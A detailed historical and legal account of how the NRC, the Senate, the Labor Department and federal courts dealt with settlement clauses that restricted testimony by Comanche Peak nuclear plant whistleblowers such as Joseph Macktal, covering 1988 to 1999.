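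Senator Breaux, who chaired that hearing, was satisfied with the CASE agreement, which he could read in full. He also praised TU Electric's lawyer, saying of the company's settlements with workers and CASE that "at no time did you try and restrict their ability to participate or testify". His praise for the private settlements counts for less than the staff's later review, because the staff had the settlement papers.

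### What the public lost with the hearing

Workers were free to call the NRC, but that did not give anyone a hearing. CASE was the only intervenor left when it settled, so its withdrawal left nobody to contest the company's evidence before the board. "Those issues have been swept under the table," Brink said, citing the storage of radioactive fuel and the Kapton-insulated wiring that had also worried Macktal.

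In October 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1989) told Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, who had forwarded letters from constituents, that dismissing the hearings did not resolve the issues. Its staff would continue to review and inspect the company's repairs, and it would pursue any safety concern brought to it. It would not allow fuel loading until it had acceptably resolved everything important to safe operation. Inspection reports were available at the county library in Glen Rose.

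A further NRC letter in November did not persuade two of those constituents, Kendall and Virginia McCook. In a reply that Bentsen (1989) passed on, they wrote that the agency's remarks "gloss over serious problems". They alleged that the plant contained over a million inadequate fasteners and thousands of bad welds. By then Brink's group had spent a full day presenting its allegations to NRC officials, and a transcript was to be published.

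The public could still speak, and the NRC would listen, but an intervenor could do much more. A meeting with staff does not produce a ruling by a separate panel that can refuse to authorise a licence. CASE itself gave the strongest argument for the value of the hearings in 1993, when it told the NRC that the hearings had forced TU Electric to prove the plant safe or face a serious threat of losing its licence. If the hearings did that much, the public probably lost something when they ended.

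Ellis and Garde argued that by 1988 there was little more to gain from the hearings. The whistleblowers working with CASE thought the new plan for the pipe supports looked good. Ellis said that at the session due in August 1988 she could have contested only how the company carried out the plan, which the hearings gave her no good way to monitor. Garde said it was "frankly impossible to ultimately prevail" if the aim was to stop a plant. Counsil said the settlement avoided further delay and freed resources for safety reviews.

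Their argument explains why CASE might sensibly have left, but it is less help to residents who wanted to raise other issues, such as the wiring. According to the Texas Observer, the NRC's position was that CASE had raised all the substantive questions and that its settlement should count as answering them. The NRC could hold this view about the hearing and still tell Bentsen that its staff had work to do. But the NRC's position meant that CASE's decision to stop effectively bound people who had no part in that decision.

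### What CASE could do from inside

CASE called the deal an exchange of one process for another. The new process gave CASE information sooner than most intervenors got it, but little formal power. Under draft rules for the Operations Review Committee, included with the NRC's meeting summary, a TU Electric executive would appoint every member, and the committee would advise that executive. It would have to meet at least once a quarter in the plant's first year of operation and every six months after that.

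In her first major recommendation, Ellis asked for a cold hydrostatic test, which would put the pipes under higher pressure than the standard hot-water test. She said this would come closer to emergency conditions. TU Electric ran the standard test and a modified cold test at less pressure than she wanted. The Texas Observer reported that Ellis was "reasonably sure" the modified test was partly a response to her request.

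During the standard test in spring 1989, about a third of the valves meant to stop water from flowing backwards malfunctioned, and the leaking water was hot enough to blister the paint on 300 feet of pipe. CASE's presence had not exposed the fault, which came to light only because an employee had left another valve open by mistake. TU Electric and the NRC told the public three weeks later.

CASE's best example concerned scaling calculations, which affected the calibration of the plant's instruments. An employee had raised doubts about them in November 1987 and had a Labor Department complaint pending when CASE settled. He later settled the complaint but still had concerns. CASE hired a consultant, Owen Thero, to work with him, and TU Electric arranged a special audit in which both men took part. In July 1990 CASE sent the NRC a 445-page report with 1,742 pages of attachments.

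The NRC staff and TU Electric disagreed with CASE about how much the problem mattered, and the dispute took more than three years to resolve. But TU Electric made changes, and in late 1991 an NRC inspection team called the company's scaling programme a strength. CASE said it could never have gone into the subject so deeply in the hearings. The dispute is also good evidence that at least one worker who settled kept pressing his concerns, with CASE's help.

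Even so, CASE had to persuade either the company or the NRC staff, and neither had to agree with it. By March 1993, when the NRC was considering a full-power licence for Unit 2, CASE's rights had shrunk mostly to the committee seat, and the stipulation was due to expire on 13 July. CASE expected the major concerns to be dealt with by then, but some issues to remain open. One issue it was still trying to resolve was the control of work involving radiation.

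## How the NRC changed its position, 1988 to 1990

The NRC first heard of Joseph Macktal when the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported some of his allegations. Its Texas office opened a file in January 1986, and officials interviewed him twice that March. *In re Joseph J. Macktal* (1989), an NRC order from a later dispute, recounts what followed. On 22 December 1986, eleven days before the date on his settlement with Brown & Root, the staff issued an inspection report on his technical points and gave copies to his lawyers. In August 1987 another NRC office mailed him the report and asked what he thought of it, but the letter came back as undeliverable.

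The agency had no more contact with him until the autumn of 1988, when his settlement became an issue in the licensing case.

### A late petition and the first answer

On 11 August 1988, about a month after the licensing board dismissed the case, Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation (CFUR), which had left the case in 1982, asked to rejoin it. Its *Request for Hearing and Petition for Leave to Intervene* (1988) called CASE's agreement with TU Electric unprecedented. On 10 September, CFUR obtained papers that Macktal's new lawyers had filed with the Labor Department. *CFUR's First Supplement to Its August 11, 1988 Request for Hearing* (1988), which included an affidavit from Macktal, then argued to the NRC that he had safety concerns and that an illegal agreement had stopped him from raising them. Macktal told reporters much the same, and three Texas newspapers ran stories about him on 13 September.

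The NRC's five commissioners, who are known as the Commission and rank above its staff and licensing boards, decided the petition themselves. They denied it on 21 December 1988, in a decision numbered CLI-88-12. Under NRC rules, they had to weigh five factors:

- whether CFUR had good cause for filing late
- whether it had other ways to protect its interest
- how far it could help develop a sound record
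- how far existing parties would represent its interest
- how far it would broaden the issues or delay the case

A group without good cause had to make a compelling case on the other four factors. Johnson (1990), in *Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the appeals court opinion that reviewed the decision, explains how the Commission applied this test. CFUR said it had run out of money in 1982 and had relied on CASE, which was tax-exempt and better at raising funds. The Commission replied that CFUR, by leaving, had accepted the risk that it would be dissatisfied with CASE's representation. The Commission agreed that CFUR had no other way to protect its interest and that no existing party would represent it, but gave these points less weight. It weighed heavily against CFUR the group's six-year absence, its failure to name the witnesses it would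 call, and the issues it would add to a case that was already over.

Although it did not have to, the Commission also discussed Macktal's settlement agreement. It withheld his name because he had signed confidentiality agreements with the NRC in 1986. It found that the settlement agreement did not prohibit him from taking his concerns to the NRC staff, and added, "we do not see a violation of federal law or NRC regulation."

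The Commission read the contract fairly on whether Macktal could talk to the staff. It was probably also right that he had not broken an NRC rule on settlement terms, since the NRC had none until 1990. But CFUR was asking for a hearing, and the silence clause restricted testimony at hearings. The Commission's finding that Macktal could talk privately to an inspector did not address the complaint that the clause could deprive a licensing board of a witness. By commenting on federal law, the Commission also gave an opinion on a contract that Macktal was already asking the Labor Department to set aside.

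### The Commission withdraws its comments

On 16 December, Macktal had asked to join the case only to explain his view of the agreement. Five days later, the Commission denied CFUR's petition. It did not decide his motion because TU Electric and the NRC staff had not yet had a chance to respond to it. He then asked the commissioners to reconsider and to delete their discussion of the settlement, which he said contained "serious errors of law" and might prejudice his labour case. He had reason to worry, since Brown & Root could have told the Labor Department that the industry's safety regulator had looked at the agreement and found nothing wrong.

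The Commission denied both motions on 20 April 1989 in CLI-89-06, the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1989). Macktal had not addressed the five factors, and only a party could ask for reconsideration. The Commission also thought its earlier remarks could not bind the Labor Department, because neither Macktal nor Brown & Root had been a party to the December decision.

But the NRC then gave him much of what he wanted. It withdrew any comment it had made on whether the agreement was acceptable or legal, said it had never intended a "stamp of approval", and left the question to the Labor Department, where his case was pending. It also acknowledged that its decision on CFUR "should not have depended on anything in the agreement at all".

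The Commission therefore did not call the silence clause improper in either decision. In December it saw no violation of law, and in April it took no position. In a footnote to the April decision, it repeated that the agreement did not stop Macktal from going to the staff. Macktal had admitted withholding information from the staff in 1986, which the Commission called regrettable, and it asked him to report any remaining concerns promptly.

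The NRC's changed view of silence clauses did not help CFUR get the hearing back. The Commission conceded that Macktal's presence might have helped the group contribute to the record, but said this could not make up for the lack of good cause. In April 1990 the appeals court upheld the denial. Judge Johnson accepted that CASE's settlement had surprised CFUR but agreed that the group had taken that risk. He treated the dispute over Macktal's agreement as moot because the Commission had withdrawn its comments and the Secretary of Labor had by then refused to enforce the clause. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to an NRC litigation report.

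### The letter of 27 April 1989

A week after CLI-89-06, the NRC staff went much further than the Commission had. Victor Stello, the agency's senior staff official, wrote to every company that had a reactor operating licence, had applied for one, or held a construction permit. The mailing list includes more than 50 utilities. In a letter to Senator Phil Gramm of Texas, the NRC (1992) said it had also written to reactor vendors, major engineering firms, fuel facilities and large users of radioactive materials.

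Stello told the companies to review their current and past agreements for restrictive clauses. In its reply to the NRC, Duke Power understood this to cover Section 210 settlements and any other agreement affecting the pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Workers Silence Probed* (1989) quoted the notice's examples of a restrictive clause, which included "prohibiting or in any way limiting" an employee, or the employee's lawyer, from giving safety information to an NRC staff member. Including lawyers made sense because Macktal's agreement had bound his lawyers too.

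The quoted example was about conversations with NRC staff and did not mention testimony. The notice said its examples were not exhaustive, but a company with an agreement like Macktal's could have argued, as the Commission had, that the agreement left the worker free to talk to the NRC.

The next day Stello sent a copy to Louis Austin at Brown & Root, with a covering letter that said its contents "may also be pertinent" to the company's dealings with its employees. If Brown & Root found a restrictive clause, it should promptly tell the worker to disregard it, that the worker could come to the NRC at any time without fear of retribution, and that the company would not enforce it. It should also report the clause to the NRC by 31 July. (The 1992 letter to Gramm gives the deadline as 1 July, which seems to be a mistake.)

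These instructions could help a worker who feared a lawsuit much more than a Commission ruling on what a contract meant, because the company itself would tell the worker that it would not sue. But the promise covered only communication with the NRC. In *Macktal v. Brown Root* (1993), the Secretary of Labor noted that Brown & Root had waived any right to stop Macktal from discussing safety with the NRC, but found it unclear whether the waiver or the NRC's directive covered other agencies, including the Labor Department. A worker could therefore be free to tell an NRC inspector about a bad weld but still be unsure about giving evidence in a colleague's retaliation case.

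Pressure from Congress probably helped bring about the letter. A Senate subcommittee was already investigating the agreements and was about to hold a hearing. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Macktal's motions had also been leading the Commission to reconsider since December. On 3 May an NRC official told The Washington Post that the Commission had "backed off a little" from its initial position. That was a fair description of CLI-89-06, but it understated the letter, which told a whole industry not to enforce such clauses.

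The NRC later stated its view more firmly in a reply to a worker at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, who had complained about a settlement that Connecticut Light and Power and a contractor had offered him. The agency told him it had concluded in the first half of 1989 that a number of signed agreements contained restrictive provisions, and that those provisions were void and unenforceable.

### The Senate hearing

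John Breaux's Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation met on 4 May 1989. The title of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' hearing record, *Comanche Peak and Rancho Seco nuclear powerplants* (1989), refers to "secret settlement agreements restricting testimony". (Rancho Seco, a plant in California, was there for an unrelated matter, the economic incentives affecting how it ran.)

The subcommittee had announced two days earlier, as Burns reported, that it had found at least two deals in which Texas nuclear workers took money and agreed not to testify at licensing hearings. One of them was Macktal's. The subcommittee was investigating at least one more to find out how common the practice was and whether it was legal. Breaux said such deals had frightening implications for nuclear safety. The subcommittee had also documented that Gibbs & Hill, another Comanche Peak contractor, had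 paid an employee $30,000, according to The Washington Post's *NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle Blowers Silence* (1989).

Macktal and Austin testified. Macktal described his safety concerns and what he alleged were bribes to drop his case and withhold testimony. He had told Korosec he was not interested in money and wanted to be free of the agreement so he could testify further about the plant. But he had also complained about how little of the money his lawyers left him, while other workers were settling for much larger sums.

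TU Electric questioned Macktal's motives. Its spokesman told Korosec that Macktal had used his right to raise safety concerns and had not raised the issue of the agreement until more than a year after he left his job. The spokesman found it "difficult to believe his motivation is the safety of the plant". He may have been right, but Macktal's motives mattered little to whether companies should be able to buy such promises. If Macktal knew of a faulty circuit, the NRC needed to hear about it even if he was angry about the money.

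### What the companies reported

The April letter became a survey of the industry's agreements. Some companies did not make clear what they had reviewed, and others sent no formal answer, so NRC staff telephoned them. *Settlement Agreements* (Quay, 1989) records a call to Nebraska Public Power District in July. *Responses to Mr. Stello's Letter of April 27, 1987* (Hannon, 1989; the year in the title is an error) describes four more checks by 21 August.

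| Company and plant | Why the staff checked | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska Public Power District | Its reply did not appear to cover settlements | It had reviewed all agreements, including settlements |
| Cleveland Electric Illuminating, Perry | No formal reply | It had reviewed all agreements, including contractors' |
| Union Electric, Callaway | No formal reply | It had reviewed all agreements, including contractors' and subcontractors', and found no restrictive clauses |
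| Wisconsin Electric, Point Beach | No formal reply | It had read the letter as being about Section 210 only, and had not reviewed contractors' agreements |
| Toledo Edison, Davis-Besse | Its reply appeared to cover only settlements | None of its labour or other employment agreements restricted contact with the NRC or other government agencies |

On 29 August the NRC wrote to Breaux that licensees had identified 18 agreements with clauses that could be construed as restrictive. The number appears in a letter by Colvin (1989) of the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, an industry group. In September the group objected that the NRC was writing a rule based on a single case and without waiting for the companies' replies, but it withdrew the objection after seeing the letter to Breaux.

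That concession is good evidence that Macktal's agreement was not an isolated case. The industry group had strong reason to keep arguing that it was, and a company had little to gain from falsely reporting a silence clause to the NRC.

The number is much weaker evidence of how common such clauses were. It is hard to treat 18 as a minimum or a maximum, because a cautious company might have reported a vaguely worded clause that had never worried anyone, while another might have read its own clause generously and reported nothing. There was also no count of all the settlements that companies had reviewed, and 18 would be a large share of 30 settlements but a small share of 1,000.

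Leaving out contractors was a serious gap. Brown & Root and Gibbs & Hill were both contractors, so a utility that searched only its own files could have missed agreements like the two that led to the Senate hearing. Point Beach did not check its contractors. An NRC index entry summarises another reply as saying that the licensee itself "has not entered into" any settlement with restrictive clauses, which could be true even if its contractors had. Stello had written to the major contractors separately, but the two sets of letters could still have missed a smaller firm.

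Through the telephone checks, the staff learned which agreements a company said it had reviewed. They could not tell whether the company had read those agreements correctly, because they relied on its answers. Reading every settlement in the industry would have been a much larger job, and the calls did reveal that the review at Point Beach had been narrow.

The NRC read the agreements that companies submitted. When it found potentially restrictive language, it told the worker by certified letter to disregard any limit on talking to the NRC and asked about any safety issue the worker had withheld because of the agreement. Three people, including Macktal, did not get a letter because the agency was already in touch with them about their agreements. This was a better check than asking the companies, since only the workers could say what they had withheld. But the letters went only to workers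 whose agreements the companies had turned in, so the NRC could not use them to find agreements that companies had missed or concealed.

In reply to a letter of 22 September 1989 about CFUR's concerns, the NRC said it had acted to ensure that restrictive language had not prevented anyone from disclosing safety issues. In 1992 it told Gramm about the certified letters, but did not say how many workers had replied or whether any had reported something new. Those details would have been the best available evidence of what safety information the clauses had kept from the agency.

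Outsiders could not easily judge the 18 agreements. In October 1989 Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm representing Macktal, asked the NRC for a long list of settlements, including ones mentioned in replies from Omaha Public Power District, Pacific Gas & Electric and Arizona Public Service. Two months later Colvin wrote that the circumstances of the 18 were still not public because the agreements required confidentiality.

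### The motel meeting and the subpoena

The NRC was also investigating how Brown & Root had tried to settle with Macktal. In a second affidavit, dated 27 December 1988, Macktal alleged that he had spent several hours with Austin and a company lawyer in a motel in Stephenville, Texas. Afterwards, he said, Austin telephoned and offered to settle if Macktal would "completely forget everything to do with Comanche Peak and move to Arizona". The NRC's request for an investigation dates the meeting to late April, but its paper on the results gives late 1986.

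In April 1989, Stello asked the NRC's Office of Investigations to take up the case, writing that several of the events Macktal described would, if true, raise serious concerns about the integrity of the people involved. On 1 May the Commission told the office to start as soon as possible. Stello wanted the investigation finished within 90 days, but it took about a year.

Much of the delay came from trying to interview Macktal. By the Commission's count, investigators and technical staff asked him or his lawyers for an interview more than ten times between 1 March and late June. One request was to interview him while he was in Washington for the Senate hearing. He declined, and on 5 June the investigators served him with a subpoena to appear ten days later in Arlington, Texas.

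*Joseph J. Macktal* (Hayes, 1989), a memo by the head of the investigations office, lists the conditions that Macktal's lawyer, Stephen Kohn, set on 13 June for an interview with Macktal. The interview had to be in Washington, under a grant of confidentiality, and with at least 30 days' notice. The investigators, who had offered to postpone it by up to five days, rejected the conditions and prepared to enforce the subpoena.

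The Commission rejected Macktal's objections to the Arlington interview on 22 June. He lived less than two hours away, and the plant, the investigators and their records were all in Texas. His main concern seemed to be the cost of bringing his lawyer from Washington, and the Commission did not think the government had to spare him that cost. But it moved the interview to 6 July, which gave him the 30 days he had asked for.

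Confidentiality was a harder question. Macktal wanted the NRC to disguise which inspections resulted from his allegations, so that TU Electric could not trace them to him. He could hardly ask it to hide his name, because he had already testified to the Senate. The Commission said he had never explained what harm he feared, even though the staff had repeatedly asked. It offered to reconsider confidentiality after the interview, but that gave him little assurance before he spoke. He also had some reason to distrust the agency, which had revoked his earlier confidentiality in January and, he believed, had mishandled his allegations in 1986.

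Macktal did not appear in July. The matter then went to a federal court, as Taylor (1990) recounts in *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root*. Macktal came to court alone on 18 August and got a postponement so that his lawyers could attend on 11 September. He came alone again that day, and the judge ordered him to testify a week later. He gave the interview on 18 September 1989, accompanied by Michael Kohn, another of his lawyers.

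By the summer of 1989, distrust of the NRC and the cost of a lawyer seem to have kept him away from the agency, rather than the settlement. None of the objections in the Commission's order concerned the settlement. The Commission had told him in April that he was free to speak, and he had just spoken publicly to a Senate subcommittee. Even so, the agreement may have worried him in 1987, when he had no such assurance and Brown & Root could demand its money back.

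### The findings of May 1990

The investigators also interviewed Austin, Garde, former Brown & Root lawyer Glen Magnuson, and Senate committee lawyer Dan Berkovitz. On 25 April 1990, Hayes sent their report to Taylor, who had taken over Stello's post (Hayes 1990, *Comanche Peak Steam Electric Station*). Taylor gave the Commission the results on 23 May.

The evidence "failed to disclose any illegal activity" by Austin or Brown & Root in connection with the meetings. Macktal had made the first contact, and Austin had agreed to see him. The investigators found no indication that the offer was anything other than an offer to settle the labour case. The staff recommended no further action.

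The investigation's conclusion clears Brown & Root of the bribery allegation as far as the evidence went. It does not establish exactly what Austin said on the telephone, which would have been difficult to do more than two years later. Even if Macktal quoted him correctly, telling someone to "forget everything" about a plant could mean dropping a lawsuit or keeping quiet about safety. The investigation concerned Austin's dealings with Macktal and did not determine whether the written silence clause was lawful.

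The NRC's technical staff also interviewed Macktal, on the same day as the investigators, and found that he raised no safety issue that was new to them. He either elaborated on what he had already told the agency or repeated what other people had alleged.

This does not settle whether silence clauses are harmful. Macktal had given the NRC his main allegations in March 1986, months before anyone proposed the clause, so it had less to suppress than it might have with another worker. The staff were comparing his account with what they knew in September 1989, after years of reinspection at the plant, so an issue that someone else had raised in 1988 would not count as new, even if Macktal could have raised it in early 1987. The staff were also judging the value of information from a man who accused them of mishandling his earlier reports, although their conclusion was not implausible.

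The staff could also judge only what was new to them, not what a licensing board would lose if it could not question a witness like Macktal. The result for one electrician does not rule out the danger that someone else who signs such a clause will know something important.

But the finding counts against the strongest claims that Macktal and CFUR made. They said the agreement had kept real safety concerns from the regulator, and CFUR wanted to reopen the licensing of a nuclear plant partly for that reason. When Macktal had to answer questions, with a lawyer present and NRC engineers listening, he named no hazard that the staff had missed. He may have held something back, but he had been demanding to be heard for a year. In April 1992 he wrote to Gramm with a list of safety issues from a September 1989 affidavit. The NRC replied that it already had the affidavit, had resolved the issues when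 he first raised them, and found nothing new in his letter.

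## The Labor Department and the courts on silence clauses, 1989 to 1999

In April 1989 the Commission left the legality of Macktal's agreement to the Labor Department. Two weeks later, on 3 May, Chairman Lando Zech wrote to Secretary of Labor Elizabeth Dole that settlements impeding communication with the NRC were "clearly contrary to the policy objectives" of the Energy Reorganization Act. A footnote in *Macktal v. Brown Root* quotes the letter. That July, Dole ruled on a silence clause in the case of another Comanche Peak worker.

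### Polizzi v. Gibbs & Hill

Lorenzo Mario Polizzi was a mechanical engineer at the plant for the contractor Gibbs & Hill. (The NRC's 1990 rule notice spells his name "Pollizi".) In October 1986 he sent his supervisors a memo about a possible flaw in the pipe rupture analysis, which is used to work out what a burst pipe would damage. In findings sent with an April 1988 NRC letter, Labor Department investigators said that Gibbs & Hill responded by moving him to New York, while its other permanent mechanical engineers got new jobs at Comanche Peak. In February 1987 the company gave him a layoff notice and a form about proprietary information. He refused to sign the form because he planned to go to the NRC, and he contacted the agency the next day. The company rehired him in March for a job in Tennessee and dismissed him in May.

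The investigators concluded that retaliation had played a part in this. Gibbs & Hill maintained that Polizzi's safety complaint had no merit and that another employee had made similar ones without suffering for it. The company appealed, but the two sides settled, so the department never made a final ruling on retaliation. Polizzi had asked for $150,000, or three years' salary, plus legal fees. Senate sources told The Washington Post that he got $30,000.

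In return he accepted a broad silence clause. According to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2008), the things he promised not to do included:

- giving information or help to the Labor Department when it investigated whistleblower complaints against Gibbs & Hill or related companies
- helping any federal or state agency investigate or prosecute a charge of discrimination or wrongful employment practices
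- testifying voluntarily, or otherwise taking part, in any proceeding or investigation about one power station, including NRC licensing and safety cases and state hearings on electricity rates

The NRC noted in 1990 that the clause also expressly allowed Polizzi to bring all his safety concerns to the agency, as long as he did not appear voluntarily as a witness in an NRC proceeding. The two accounts are somewhat hard to reconcile, since a worker who reports a bad pipe will often need to take part in the investigation that follows. But Polizzi's agreement clearly stated that he could take his concerns to the NRC, which Macktal's did not. In December 1988 the Commission had seen nothing unlawful in Macktal's agreement, partly because it thought he was also free to do so.

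Dole held on 18 July 1989 that Polizzi's clause was void as against public policy. She reasoned that a settlement is a contract, and that a promise is unenforceable under contract law if it tends to injure the public, even if it breaks no statute and has caused no actual injury. Quoting a 1972 Supreme Court labour case, she said the clause would "dry up" channels of communication that government agencies needed. Her own department, for example, would have had trouble judging another engineer's complaint against Gibbs & Hill if the clause had kept Polizzi from disclosing how the company treated people who complained.

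She also relied on *EEOC v. Cosmair*, an age discrimination case from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas. The court had said that an employee can give up the right to collect money on a claim but not the right to file a charge with the EEOC. A release resembles a waiver of the first right, and a silence clause resembles a waiver of the second.

Dole was right not to treat Polizzi's freedom to talk to the NRC as enough. Polizzi could presumably still have answered a subpoena, but someone has to know that a witness exists, and roughly what he might say, before requesting a subpoena. Her reasoning also did not depend on whether Polizzi knew anything important. That would make it harder for a company to defend a silence clause by showing that the worker had nothing left to tell, as Brown & Root later tried to do with Macktal.

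She voided the clause but enforced the rest of the settlement, mainly because Gibbs & Hill had written to her waiving the clause. The letter was ambiguous, so she had ruled on the clause as if there were no waiver. She also thought the clause was a side matter, because most of its restrictions had little to do with whether the company had retaliated against Polizzi.

### Why a judge had to read the settlement

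The second point the NRC took from *Polizzi* was that the Labor Department's judges had a duty to review a settlement before dismissing a case. In most private lawsuits the judge has no such duty and must let the two sides end the case if they agree to in writing.

Section 210 was different because Congress had made the Secretary a party to the settlement. The Secretary had to issue an order on every complaint unless the case ended in a settlement that the Secretary had "entered into", with the worker's participation and consent. In practice the department reviewed what the two sides had agreed, but did not negotiate or sign the settlements. A judge had to recommend whether the terms were fair, adequate and reasonable, and the settlement then needed the Secretary's approval.

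The department had applied this to Macktal two years before *Polizzi*. His judge recommended dismissing the case at both sides' request, but on 11 May 1987 the Secretary ordered them to submit the agreement. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), Brown & Root and Macktal's original lawyers refused and asked the Secretary to reconsider. Macktal, who was unhappy with the deal, eventually learned of the order through his new lawyers and delivered a copy, without which the department might have waited a long time to see paragraph 3.

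Other employers also resisted. In *Hoffman v. Fuel Economy Contracting*, decided in August 1989, the companies argued that the ordinary rules of civil procedure let them end a case by agreement. Dole replied that these cases could reveal public dangers as well as private harm. In *Bittner v. Fuel Economy Contracting*, that December, the employer argued that her review was now pointless because the NRC had already prohibited clauses that restricted reports to it. She answered that her department needed information for its own investigations. She added that even the private terms of a settlement affected the public, because workers who saw a colleague get too little money, or lose any chance of being rehired, might decide not to report a hazard.

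The review was not always thorough. In 1993 a judge recommended approving one settlement partly on the assumption that the lawyers on both sides had reached a reasonable result, and the Secretary approved it without commenting on that assumption. The review requirement also applied only to settlements of complaints before the department. A company that settled a lawsuit in a state court, or paid a worker who had not yet complained to anyone, did not have to show the terms to a Labor Department judge.

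### Macktal's claim of duress

Macktal wanted a hearing on his dismissal and the whole agreement set aside, not just paragraph 3. *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* (1998), a later Administrative Review Board decision in the case, lists the arguments he made to Dole. He said that there was no valid agreement, that pressure from his lawyers and lack of money had forced him into it, that the illegal clause invalidated the rest, and that he could withdraw at any time until she approved it.

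On 14 November 1989 Dole rejected all of these arguments. She struck paragraph 3 as contrary to public policy, enforced everything else and dismissed his case. Courts sometimes enforce the rest of a contract if the unenforceable clause was not an essential part of the exchange, and she found that paragraph 3 was not essential.

Dole had little evidence of the alleged coercion apart from Macktal's own account. He had asked her to review his lawyers' conduct but then withdrew the allegations. When she asked the lawyers to respond, they declined, citing client confidentiality. Garde denied to the NRC that she and Roisman had coerced him. So neither Dole nor the appeals court decided whether the lawyers had coerced Macktal. They considered whether the settlement would bind him even if his allegations were true.

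Macktal appealed, and on this part of the case the Fifth Circuit sided with Dole. Macktal admitted in his affidavit that he had agreed to $35,000 on 18 November 1986 "after considerable pressure", and an oral settlement is binding under federal law. He then signed two versions of the release and took his share of the money. The court also held that financial hardship from losing a job was not enough to void a settlement. A contrary rule would have put most such settlements in doubt, since most dismissed workers who settle are short of money.

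Macktal made more serious allegations against his lawyers, who he said had threatened to charge him $12,000 if he refused the deal. The court noted that a client can hire another lawyer or sue the first one, so it thought Dole could reasonably make Macktal, and not Brown & Root, bear the risk of his own lawyers' misconduct. That is hard on an unemployed electrician, who might not have been able to afford another lawyer. But the opposite rule would let a worker cancel a settlement because of a quarrel with his lawyers that the employer may have known nothing about.

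The court also let Dole hold him to his original consent while she reviewed the agreement. Otherwise either side could have withdrawn while waiting for her decision, which took more than two years in this case.

### Approve it or reject it

On 20 February 1991, the Fifth Circuit accepted only one of Macktal's arguments, but overturned the order because of it. Judge Wisdom wrote that Section 210 gave the Secretary three ways to end a case. She could order relief for the worker, deny the complaint, or enter into a settlement to which she, the worker and the company all agreed. She could enter into a settlement by approving one that the worker and the company had negotiated. But if she struck out a clause and enforced the rest, she was imposing a settlement that neither of them had agreed to.

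Wisdom compared this with *Evans v. Jeff D.*, a 1986 Supreme Court case about disabled children in Idaho. The state had offered broad improvements in their education and care if they gave up their claim to legal fees. An appeals court kept the improvements and threw out the fee waiver. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court could not do that, because a judge who dislikes a term can refuse the settlement but cannot make the parties accept different terms.

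The remaining question was whether paragraph 3 was important enough for this to matter. The court called a term "material" if a party could not customarily change it without the others' consent, and paragraph 3 easily met that test. Even if Dole was right that the clause was not essential to the bargain, she could not remove it on her own.

The court left in place the Labor Secretary's ruling that the clause was against public policy. Her department had to accept the agreement with paragraph 3, reject the whole agreement, or get both sides to consent to a new one.

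### The order of 13 October 1993

The decision took more than two years, and by then Robert Reich was Secretary. Brown & Root urged him to approve the agreement as written, arguing that paragraph 3 no longer had any effect because Macktal had told government agencies everything he knew and the NRC had directed companies not to enforce such clauses. Macktal replied that any of the "Comanche Peak companies" named in the agreement might still sue him, and that approval would amount to a judge endorsing an illegal deal.

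Reich rejected the agreement. He said Brown & Root's argument was only a prediction of what a court might do if somebody tried to enforce the clause. It was unclear whether the company's waiver and the NRC's directive covered other agencies, or whether Brown & Root had waived the clause for all the other companies and people the clause protected.

He was more concerned about workers elsewhere. If he approved an agreement with a term the department had already found contrary to public policy, employers might seem free to use similar language again, and other whistleblowers could not be expected to know the "subtle nuances" that made this clause harmless. He therefore preferred a "prophylactic approach" to questionable language. This was a better answer than the one about what a court might do, because even if Macktal had nothing left to say and nothing to fear, another worker who read such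 a clause might have something to say and be afraid to say it.

Brown & Root also argued that, as a matter of contract law, Macktal had already given up his claim:

- By accepting $35,000, he had settled the claim, which lawyers call accord and satisfaction.
- By keeping the money after the NRC and Dole had declared paragraph 3 unenforceable, and after the company had waived it, he had ratified a settlement without that paragraph.
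- The release he signed was a separate contract and still bound him.

The ratification argument had some force, because people who want to cancel a deal are usually expected to return what they got for it, and Macktal had not. Reich did not say whether the argument would have succeeded in an ordinary contract case. The Fifth Circuit had told him to accept or reject the agreement as written, and he thought a version without paragraph 3 would be a new contract that he had no power to consider. The release's own wording tied it to the settlement, so the release could not remain in force without it.

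In a footnote, Reich added that Brown & Root had paid voluntarily, before it had a valid settlement under the Energy Reorganization Act. Neither side was entitled to treat the deal as final until the Secretary approved it. Brown & Root could have protected itself by making payment conditional on that approval.

The department took up ratification again in *Khandelwal v. Southern California Edison* (1998), where an employee had signed a severance agreement that barred him from filing a whistleblower complaint. The company said he had ratified that term by keeping the money. The department answered that terms contrary to public policy "cannot be validated by ratification". This would have defeated an attempt to revive paragraph 3, but Brown & Root argued instead that Macktal had ratified the rest of his settlement.

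Macktal had also asked Reich to punish Brown & Root by awarding him the case without a hearing. He accused the company of conspiring to conceal information from the NRC and of falsely denying that the agreement suppressed testimony. Reich refused. He regarded the alleged falsehood as a dispute about how to describe the agreement, and he pointed out that neither the Labor Department nor the NRC had yet declared such terms improper when the parties settled. He sent the case back to a judge for a hearing.

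### How the retaliation claim ended

Macktal got his hearing in February 1996, ten years after he filed his complaint. He still had the settlement money. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. United States Department of Labor* (1999), Brown & Root argued that his refusal to return it had extinguished his claim. But the Secretary had addressed that issue in a July 1995 order, which the company did not appeal, and the court said it could not consider the issue four years later.

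Macktal had not contacted any government agency before he left Brown & Root, and this still weakened his case, as it had in 1986. Congress protected complaints to employers in 1992 but did not extend the change to older cases. He had only a handwritten memo of 3 January 1986, his reply to a counselling report about 15 absences and early departures during 1985. In it he wrote that he planned to file a complaint with the NRC. He also wrote, "I wish to be relieved of my duties" until government agencies could resolve matters. Brown & Root ended his employment within hours.

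The judge found for the company in November 1996. Macktal then went to the Administrative Review Board, which by then made the department's final decisions in these cases, and it ruled against him in January 1998. He had testified that he meant to ask to be relieved of his current duties and given work that did not break NRC procedures. The board thought managers would have needed "considerable mental gymnastics" to work that out. Macktal had not mentioned a transfer while they were processing his departure, and they had told him they had no reason to fire him and wanted him to keep working.

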